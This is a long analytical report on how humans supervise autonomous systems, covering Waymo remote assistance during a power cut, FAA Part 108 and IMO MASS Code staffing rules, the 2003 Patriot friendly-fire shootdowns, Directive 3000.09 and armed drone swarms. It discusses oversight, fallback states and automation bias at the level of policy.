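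Remote assistance costs more as fleets grow. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026). If each car made one 30-second request an hour, the fleet would keep 167 people continuously busy, and at four requests an hour it would keep 667 busy. Waymo expects better software to keep reducing requests per mile, which would lower both figures. However, with more cars in each city, one power cut can stop more of them.

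Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, puts fewer cars in service. This works well if demand for the agents' help builds slowly, but less well if hundreds of cars are already carrying passengers when the traffic lights fail.

Cars could also send fewer questions. When Waymo marks a region as blacked out, one decision replaces hundreds of confirmations, much as a swarm commander gives one instruction to a group. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. That is plausible for dark traffic lights if agents almost always confirmed what the software was about to do. Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer changed a car's decision, a figure needed to judge whether the confirmations were worth the delay.

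A decision that covers a whole region can also be wrong for some intersections. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car should follow the officer instead of treating the dark light as a four-way stop. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The blackout marker also doesn't help with a crowd or a flood, so engineers would have to anticipate each cause of disruption.

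A better fallback state would help even with causes that nobody anticipated. Stopping in the lane may protect the passenger but endanger someone waiting for a fire engine. Waymo's cars can already keep driving to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In the power cut, some stayed at the intersection because they were still waiting for an answer. A time limit would cover this case. For example, after a minute without an answer, a car could cross when the way was clear and park in the first suitable space. This would need no extra staff or phone signal.

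Even this fails when the cars have nowhere to go, as on 4 July. Hundreds of cars looking for parking at once could also add to the congestion. In such cases, the company has to get its cars off the road before the streets fill up. In December, Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests began to surge, so an earlier alert could help substantially.

The fallback should come first because it limits the harm when the staff, the network and the forecast all fail. Region-wide instructions can then reduce the number of requests for help, and the company can hire enough staff to handle the remaining surge. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A company could provide some of that proof by running a drill in which real agents assist 800 simulated cars while the traffic lights and the phone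 network are both down. The drill should measure the longest time that any car blocks an intersection, because even when the average wait is short, one car could block an ambulance for much longer.

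## Rules on who commands uncrewed drones and ships

Regulators of drones and ships are reaching different conclusions about who is responsible for a vehicle that nobody steers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes to hold the company that flies a drone responsible. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wants a human master in charge of every ship, even if the master works in an office on land. The choice affects how many vehicles one person may supervise, and neither regulator has settled that number.

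### One pilot for four drones

US rules normally allow a remote pilot to fly only one drone at a time. An organisation needs a waiver from the FAA for its pilots to fly several. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an advertisement by a drone maker, describes a series of these waivers. (BVLOS, "beyond visual line of sight", means the drone is too far away for the pilot to see.) In September 2025, Las Vegas police received approval for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. By April, the FAA had simplified the process for public safety organisations and approved 12 more, including the New York and San Francisco police.

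The drones typically stay below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. They also receive the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast. These conditions reduce the risk of a mid-air collision if the pilot is busy with another drone, but they do less to protect people on the ground.

A pilot with four drones usually flies fewer than four at once. In a long police operation, the pilot can send a second drone to replace one whose battery is running low. When a new emergency call arrives, the pilot can send another drone to it while the first flies home by itself. For inspections, the pilot can start four programmed flights, even at different sites, and monitor them. Skydio does not describe a pilot handling four separate emergencies at once, which would be much harder.

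The pilot sees all the drones on one map, with live video from each, and can take manual control of any of them. One command can pause the whole group, lower it or send it home. If a drone loses its connection or its battery runs low, it returns automatically. It can also divert to a safe landing zone, or release a parachute if it goes out of control.

The FAA requires applicants to explain how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio says its software handles the flying, which leaves the pilot to coordinate. This is plausible, but the company gives no figures for how often its pilots miss a problem. In NASA's wildfire simulation, where each pilot also had four drones, most unassisted pilots missed a battery fault. An automatic return would have dealt with that fault, but it would not help if a drone with a full battery were filming the wrong house.

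### What Part 108 would change

Each waiver covers one organisation. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would set general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified companies could then fly such missions without applying for individual waivers.

The proposal would also move responsibility. Under Part 107, the existing rules for small commercial drones, the pilot is responsible for a flight. Under Part 108 it would be the operating company, according to SkyTrade, a commercial guide to drone law. The company would fill two main roles:

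- The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, security and compliance, and for making sure that staff have adequate training. Every company would need one.
- A flight coordinator would directly oversee flights. A company would need one only if the drone manufacturer's operating instructions required it.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, neither person would need a pilot's certificate, but both would need knowledge and training suited to the job. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the company's duties, which would be to design the training, keep records of it and check that staff were fit for duty. Some staff would also have to pass a government security check. Companies with riskier operations would need a certificate and a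 formal safety management system, while the rest could apply for a permit with lighter requirements.

The operations supervisor's job is to run a safe organisation, not to watch each flight, so only the flight coordinator would be on the loop. Since the manufacturer's instructions determine whether a flight needs a coordinator, the manufacturer would have considerable influence over whether anyone watches the flight.

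This also weakens any limit on the number of aircraft per person. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists limits on flight coordinators among the proposal's staffing rules, but such limits would not apply to flights that need no coordinator. A company whose drones can fly without one could add 50 more and still have nobody watching them. The final rule, which the FAA has not yet published, may or may not cap the number of aircraft per person.

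The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that it had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, takes the submission as a sign that the FAA has finished its own work, but the text is not public.

The staffing rules may have changed little. A senior transport official said at an industry event in July that the public version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026, it asked only how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and avoid each other.

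The proposed right-of-way rules attracted the most opposition. Drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near major airports, around take-off and landing, and over the most densely populated areas. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments concerned right of way. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes doubts about whether crewed aircraft could give way to drones in practice, and objections that rules varying by area would cause confusion. A pilot may not see a small drone in time, and if the drone has no flight coordinator, there may be nobody watching for the crewed aircraft.

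Drone companies mostly complain about the delay. At the July event, the head of the delivery company Zipline said investors need to know what the rules will be. The transport official replied that the department had taken longer because it wanted to avoid locking the industry into one technology.

### How many people for how many aircraft

A cap on aircraft per person would need evidence behind it. A NASA-sponsored working group on routine flights with multiple aircraft is developing ways to produce that evidence. Its former name, the m:N Working Group, stood for m people overseeing N aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes its main methods:

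- One subgroup is developing large simulations to measure when people must intervene. A company could use them to assess its fleet's safety before asking the FAA for certification.
- Another is choosing measures of workload, system performance and safety that regulators could use when approving larger fleets.
- A third is studying how remote crews should divide tasks and hand aircraft over to each other, for example at landing or after a mechanical failure.

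The group is looking for the smallest number of people who can do the job without having too much or too little to do. This is broader than calculating fan-out, because several people can share a fleet.

Sharing drones among pilots can help a lot when the drones' problems are independent. Suppose each drone needs a pilot's full attention 5 per cent of the time. If three pilots each have four drones of their own, there is about a 4 per cent chance at any moment that at least one pilot has two or more drones needing help. If the same three pilots share all 12 drones, a drone has to wait only when four or more need help at once, which has about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening.

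A drawback of the shared arrangement is that a pilot may have to help a drone they have not been watching. The handover takes time, and the new pilot may misread the situation. Sharing also helps much less when one storm affects all 12 drones. A simulation that only counts requests for help would not reveal either problem, so the working group's measures of human performance matter as much as its count of interventions.

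ASTM International is developing a related standard that would describe how autonomy changes the person's role instead of assigning the aircraft a fixed level of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues recommended much the same approach in 2013.

### A human master for every ship

IMO's rules for uncrewed ships start with the person in charge. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). The code is not mandatory, but existing treaties on safety at sea still bind the ships it covers. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it applies to cargo ships with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more. The code excludes warships, and US policy on autonomous weapons covers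 armed systems separately.

IMO's *MASS Code* calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time.

Most of the master's work may be supervision, with a different degree of control over each task:

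- Planning the voyage: software may draw up the plan, but the master approves it and any changes.
- Steering and avoiding collisions: software may do this alone within set limits. It alerts the master if conditions require the ship to leave its planned route.
- Taking over: the override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

The human is therefore in the loop for the voyage plan, which can usually wait for approval, and on the loop for steering, since a turn to avoid another ship may be too urgent to wait.

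The code treats autonomy function by function instead of giving the whole ship one level. It defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding or acting, the same four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated in 2000. The ship's documents must show which person or program performs each function and who supervises it. A regulator can then see, for example, that software watches the radar and a remote officer decides whether to enter a port in fog.

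If an uncrewed ship meets people in distress, its master must still help them when the law requires it. The ship therefore needs rescue equipment that works without crew, somewhere safe for survivors to stay and a way for them to contact the operations centre.

### Operating limits and fallback states

Each ship needs an "operational envelope", a description of where and in what conditions it can operate safely. The envelope covers weather, traffic, radio coverage and which tasks people and software perform. Each autonomous system on the ship also has its own, narrower limits. If one system exceeds its limits, the ship can continue as long as it stays within its operational envelope.

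The table shows how this might work for an invented cargo ship on a coastal route. The ship's envelope requires a working radar and a radio link to land.

| Event | The ship's condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fog blinds the cameras | Degraded, but within its envelope | Continue by radar and tell the master |
| The radio link fails | Outside its envelope | Enter a fallback state: slow down and hold position |
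| A strong current makes it impossible to hold position | The first fallback no longer works | Use a second fallback: drop anchor |
| The anchor drags | Beyond its fallback states | Start the contingency plan and send a tug |

Designers have to define the fallback states in advance, test them and show that they do not create an unacceptable risk of their own. A ship that stops in a busy channel, for example, can endanger others, much as Waymo's stopped cars did in San Francisco. Where the risk justifies it, a ship should have more than one independent fallback available at all times.

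The requirement to plan for lost communications is especially important for a ship whose master is on land. If the link fails, the master is still legally responsible for the ship but cannot control it. Safety then depends on how good the fallback is, so the company has to do most of the safety work before the ship sails.

### One master for several ships

IMO has not decided whether one master may command several uncrewed ships. The MASS Code requires each ship to have only one responsible master at a time, but this rule does not limit how many ships a master may command. According to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft prepared with other countries and with shipmasters' and transport workers' federations, a joint IMO working group supported in principle letting one master command several ships but left the conditions for later,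 and the main committee agreed. The draft proposed keeping existing crewing principles for now and studying the idea once the voluntary code was in use.

Several of the code's provisions would make it difficult for one master to command several ships. In an emergency, dedicated staff including the master should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with three ships could do this for one, but would then need someone else to take command of the other two. The rule about people on board also means one master could not command two crewed ships at once. The committee decided it did not yet need separate rules on delegating the master's tasks, though a master of several ships would have to delegate many of them.

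The code is clearer about operations centres, which may handle several ships. A centre needs a separate certificate and minimum-staffing document for each ship. If it runs several, it also needs a plan for dividing watch duties, and every government that issued one of the staffing documents must approve that plan. Adding even a second ship may require reviewing the assumptions behind the centre's approval.

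In the centre, displays should sort alerts by ship and let staff pass some ships to another workstation. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should always count as an alarm, to account for the danger of several vehicles failing together. Only one location should be able to control a ship at any moment. The CADRE rovers follow a similar rule to avoid obeying two leaders.

Remote ship operators must meet at least the qualifications set by the international seafarers' training convention and have extra training in remote operation. This standard is much higher than the one proposed in Part 108, and it makes staff more expensive. It is easier to justify for a large cargo ship, which can sink another vessel or spill its fuel, than for a small delivery drone. But seafaring experience alone does not show that someone can supervise a ship from a screen, let alone several.

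### Enough time to take over

A person who takes over a ship needs to know where it is, what is nearby and what the software has just done. The code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" but sets no minimum. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close the distance by about 740 metres a minute. If a remote master needs three minutes to understand the traffic, the ships come about 2.2 kilometres closer.

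The minimum therefore has to come from tests with people. The Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology studies how people supervise vessels from land and take control when necessary. For a regulator, the most useful trials would compare a master who has watched one ship with a master who has watched three, after a short watch and after a long, quiet one. The trials should record the slowest takeover times as well as the average.

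Under the code, companies should involve remote operators in realistic tests before a ship receives its certificate, and design watch duties that keep people attentive. The code does not specify how many operators should take part in the tests or how quickly they must respond. A company could therefore meet the testing requirement with a short test of alert, experienced staff, although Bainbridge's argument implies that operators will struggle most after years of uneventful monitoring.

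IMO plans to collect more evidence before making the rules binding. It has agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the committee asked for proposals for its December 2026 session. The committee also deferred a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction to this phase. Japan already has trials under way with four vessels and two operations centres.

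### Objections from seafarers and governments

Some of the strongest objections concern seafarers. According to IMO's record of the session, the Cook Islands said the draft paid too little attention to people and asked how seafarers, especially those from developing countries, would find other work. On safety, Captain Aly Elsayed's *MASS* questions the master's role and location and calls for adequate crewing as a precaution, even during trials.

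Adequate crewing matters because people aboard a ship can smell smoke, tighten a loose pipe or pull someone out of the water, which an officer on land cannot do. The code therefore bars companies from giving remote operators any task that they cannot do safely and effectively from land. This protects some jobs on board as long as no machine can do them.

The code allows a government to treat a remote operations centre as directly connected to the ship's bridge, so that existing watchkeeping rules can apply to the centre's staff. One delegation objected that there was too little experience to justify this yet. Another country wanted the code to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with more autonomy. Under strict liability, an injured party does not have to prove that anyone was careless, which would help when software made the decision and no individual made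 an obvious mistake.

Some delegations warned that the code should not create unintended barriers while the technology is still developing. One Sea, an industry group, asked for strict deadlines so that the binding code would not be delayed. IMO aims to adopt that code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Developing countries may need the extra time because many lack the experts to inspect these ships.

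### How far Article 14 of the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. These requirements would address several weaknesses in both sets of transport rules, but they do not apply directly to most of the AI in drones or ships, because the Act leaves uncrewed aircraft and marine equipment largely to the EU's existing transport laws. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new technical rules under those laws, so Article 14 has no single starting date for these vehicles.

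Article 14 of the EU AI Act can still apply to software used alongside uncrewed drones and ships. The Act classifies any AI system intended to set priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. If the fire service in the flooded town were in the EU, Article 14 could cover the program that decides where the rescue boat goes first, but not the one that keeps a drone away from wires. The Act excludes systems built only for military use.

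### A responsible company or a responsible master

The two approaches protect against different failures. Suppose one drone over the flooded town loses its link, lands in the water and injures a survivor. Under a waiver, investigators would look first at the remote pilot. Under Part 108, they would look at the fire service that chose the drone, trained the staff and decided how many people to put on duty. Under a rule like IMO's, they would look for the person in command of that drone when the link failed.

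Making the company responsible has a practical advantage because the most important decisions usually come before the flight. A remote pilot cannot redesign a poor fallback or hire a second pilot during a storm. If only the pilot is legally responsible, the company has less reason to spend money on either. But making the company responsible does not guarantee that anyone is watching the drone when something goes wrong.

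Naming a master guarantees that somebody has authority over the ship and makes clear in advance who may make unusual decisions, such as leaving the route to rescue people. But the master could become responsible for events they had no realistic chance to prevent, particularly if companies are allowed to give each master several ships. The code reduces this risk by requiring information, training and a working override. A limit on ships per master would reduce it further, but IMO should have results from tests of simultaneous emergencies before it sets one.

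Neither approach has enough public evidence yet to support a particular number of vehicles per person. The FAA has approved four drones per pilot, but Skydio's account includes no measure of how those pilots perform. The IMO has been more cautious about the number, but its code relies on each government to judge whether a company has enough staff. Governments with few experts will find it hard to challenge a company's calculations.

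For a fire service, the two approaches work better together. The service should be responsible for the drones' software, fallback states and staffing, and one named person should have authority over each drone at all times. If that person has to concentrate on one drone, someone else should formally take over the rest. The service can add this handover to its simulator tests.

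## Operators with a veto: Patriot missile batteries and armed drone swarms

A person given authority over a weapon may still be unable to control it. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases, people at the batteries or their headquarters had the authority to hold fire. Armed drone swarms now raise the same problem, because their software can choose routes and divide up an attack while a person keeps only the right to approve or stop it.

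### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The radar follows objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. The battery can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew sees each classification as a symbol on a screen.

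In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. Crews turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army then came to rely on it.

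In 2003, commanders assigned the batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. US batteries made 11 engagements in all, so the two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of them.

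Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, though the error rate was higher among aircraft that came within range of a battery, since many flights never did. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a system can classify almost everything correctly and still be wrong about nearly a fifth of the targets it fires on. Crews therefore had reason to doubt an alarm even if they thought the system was very accurate.

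### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its descent matched the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer, and the crew launched a missile.

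The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the aircraft's classification to its destruction, a period that would include the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the inquiry found, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have put their own lives at risk if the symbol was right, and they had little reason to think it was wrong. The inquiry identified several causes:

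- Software: the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq.
- Training: crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.
- Identification: the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. It could query the Tornado only in the encrypted Mode 4, and the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
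- Links: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
- Routing: the planners of the aircraft's return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The Tornado's crew could not use the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

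McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, examines the accident as a problem of how the parts of a system interact, which fits the inquiry's findings well. The Tornado's IFF failed, but the computer applied the criteria it had been given and the crew obeyed their rules of engagement, so checking the computer or the crew against their instructions would have revealed no error.

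### The F-16 and the Navy jet

Soon afterwards, another Patriot battery targeted a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Patriot's crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover. They were therefore not at their screens to use their veto.

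After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone readied a launcher. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. Each report seemed to confirm the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

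In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searches for its own target near the end of its flight, and it found the F/A-18.

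If Hawley is right, the person at the last safeguard did not realise that he was giving permission to fire, and a clear display of the firing mode and a separate "fire" command would have helped. They would have helped much less if Central Command is right, because in that case people considered the evidence and made a bad decision.

The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each report a false missile once in 1,000 observations, independent errors will coincide once in a million, but errors caused by the same interference could coincide once in 1,000. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries close to each other picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets. If so, a second battery's report could make operators more confident without adding much evidence.

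Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles after launch. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true, since commanders can reject a board's recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight.

### Why the veto gave so little control

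*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the decisions that left crews in this position. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army neither fully corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training, so crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Training emphasised routine drills, and the Army often gave key jobs to inexperienced people. The Army's board concluded that crews with such limited training should not operate a system this lethal. Government Executive adds that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

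Hawley argues that under these conditions, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. The military required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and developers could claim to meet the requirement by having someone at the control station. In automatic mode, operators also had few ways to influence a decision before the final choice to stop it. An operator has to detect a mistake, understand it and overrule the computer within a minute, after hours in which nothing has happened. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in 1983, but for operators who had much more time to recover.

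*Machine Failing* (2024) places the main cause even earlier, in how the Army bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, tested the system with operators near the end of development, when changing its basic design was too difficult and expensive. According to the article, more experienced crews probably would not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information.

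This is a fair objection to relying on training alone. But the British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests that training did matter. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited a few more seconds. Waiting would have been much easier to justify if they could also have seen the coalition's air traffic.

### The case for blaming identification

Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. On this view, the crew acted reasonably on bad information, and a working IFF would have protected the aircraft regardless of how the crew supervised the system.

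The fault was part of a wider problem. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained described transponders jammed by too many queries. Raytheon's spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the problems with identification and situation awareness went beyond Patriot.

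Better identification would probably have saved the Tornado, but poor identification explains the loss of the F/A-18 less well. If the system was tracking a missile that did not exist, no transponder could have answered its query. Blaming identification also overlooks that supervision is partly meant to catch equipment failures. If one in 100 coalition flights failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles. A crew who understood this would not have treated silence as strong evidence of an attack.

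The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the IFF, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. These measures support one another, because operators need independent information to use that control well.

The Air Force's first response was stricter. It barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a battery gets permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

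The Army later added Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a target. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, calls it a better solution than leaving launchers on standby. Weapon Safe would have prevented the misunderstanding in his account of the F/A-18, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might well have consented. In 2017 Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

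### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on weapons with autonomous functions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires that these weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version was still current in spring 2026. A recent law requires the department to notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's review process.

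The United States has explained that "appropriate" depends on the weapon, the situation and the function. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to control it by hand or approve each strike. A commander could exercise this judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

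- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can monitor and stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action.

The directive does not ban any of the three. Senior officials must normally review and approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the review.

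Other provisions deal more directly with what went wrong in 2003. The department must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A weapon must stay within the limits of time and place that its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays, and their training must cover its limitations. Patriot's crews in 2003 had a veto but lacked this training, so these provisions, read strictly, would have required changes before the war.

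The British campaign group Article 36 introduced a different standard, "meaningful human control", in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three conditions in 2015: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, give them effective control.

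The directive leaves officials to decide how much judgement is appropriate, and that judgement may come long before a strike. Meaningful human control puts more emphasis on what the operator knows and can do about a particular attack. Some of its supporters would require a person to approve every target, while others would accept tight limits on the area, duration and type of target instead. So neither phrase by itself requires a person to approve each strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado consciously decided to fire but lacked the information to decide well, so they would fail the second condition.

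### Armed drones that coordinate an attack

Human pilots have flown most attack drones in Ukraine by video. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone in the last few hundred metres, so some drones can now finish the attack alone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone's software follows it. The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack once the link fails.

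A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a civilian car could drive up beside the target, but the situation is unlikely to change completely. A drone that searches for 20 minutes after losing contact is much riskier, because the person who approved its mission may know nothing about the target it finds.

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets several drones coordinate an attack. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used it in more than 100 missions, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People choose the target and authorise the attack, and the drones calculate when each should strike. A mission reportedly needed three people instead of nine. The company said it had tested the software with up to 25 drones. There is no independent measurement of how often the drones hit the right target.

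In the United States, L3Harris is developing AMORPHOUS, software for commanding mixed groups of uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles. The company says one operator could control thousands of them, but this is unverified. Commanders in DARPA's unarmed exercises struggled to understand the state of much smaller groups, which is some reason for caution. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest, with prizes of up to $100 million, for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for such groups.

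Chinese state television claimed in the same month that one soldier could control about 200 drones. This claim is also unverified, and the number of drones does not show which decisions the soldier makes.

| System | What the person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with final guidance | Which target to attack | How to reach it after the link fails |
| Swarmer | The target and whether to attack | Routes, and when each drone strikes |
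| AMORPHOUS | The group's task; approval of each strike is not established | How the vehicles divide the task |
| Chinese swarm | Not established beyond overall command | Coordination between drones, according to state media |

The first two systems let software plan an attack on a target that a person has chosen. A bad route or poorly timed attack may waste a drone, but it is less likely to kill the wrong person than a bad choice of target. The distinction between planning an attack and choosing its target is less clear if the operator chooses only an area. An order to attack the vehicles in a wood, for example, leaves the software to decide which objects are vehicles, whether they are military and whether any civilians are close by.

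### The case for faster autonomy

Jamming is the strongest practical argument for letting a drone continue without its operator. A rescue drone that loses contact may be safe falling back on a default such as returning home, but if an attack drone does the same, an enemy can defeat every attack by jamming. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

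However, this supports autonomous steering more than autonomous choice of targets. Ukrainian and Russian forces also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot interrupt. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, but it lets the pilot keep control until impact.

A large swarm can also find targets faster than an operator can review them. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine and approve each target, and 30 drones each find one at the same moment, reviewing them all takes ten minutes. Most of the drones would lose their target or run low on battery while they waited. An army could add operators, but trained people are scarce, and an enemy that doesn't wait for approval could attack first.

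Speed matters most in defence, because a battery that waits for permission may be destroyed. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who have to approve each shot. The defender can reduce the danger of full automation by keeping friendly aircraft out of a small area and using the automatic mode only during an attack. The operators of an offensive swarm searching a town have no comparable way to keep civilians out of its path.

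### The case for approval

The Patriot figures show that even accurate software can be dangerous when targets are rare. Suppose a swarm searches an area with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Its software recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It would identify 19 real targets and 20 false ones. If it attacked all 39, more than half of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. An operator who independently caught nine out of ten false targets would reduce the number of false targets from 20 to two.

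The benefit depends on the operator having different information from the software. A person who sees only a red box marked "military vehicle" is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and automation bias may lead them to approve the strike. The operator needs the original image, recent information about the area and enough time to refuse. If an operator rejects almost nothing, the software may be excellent or the operator may have stopped checking. An army has to stage false targets to find out which.

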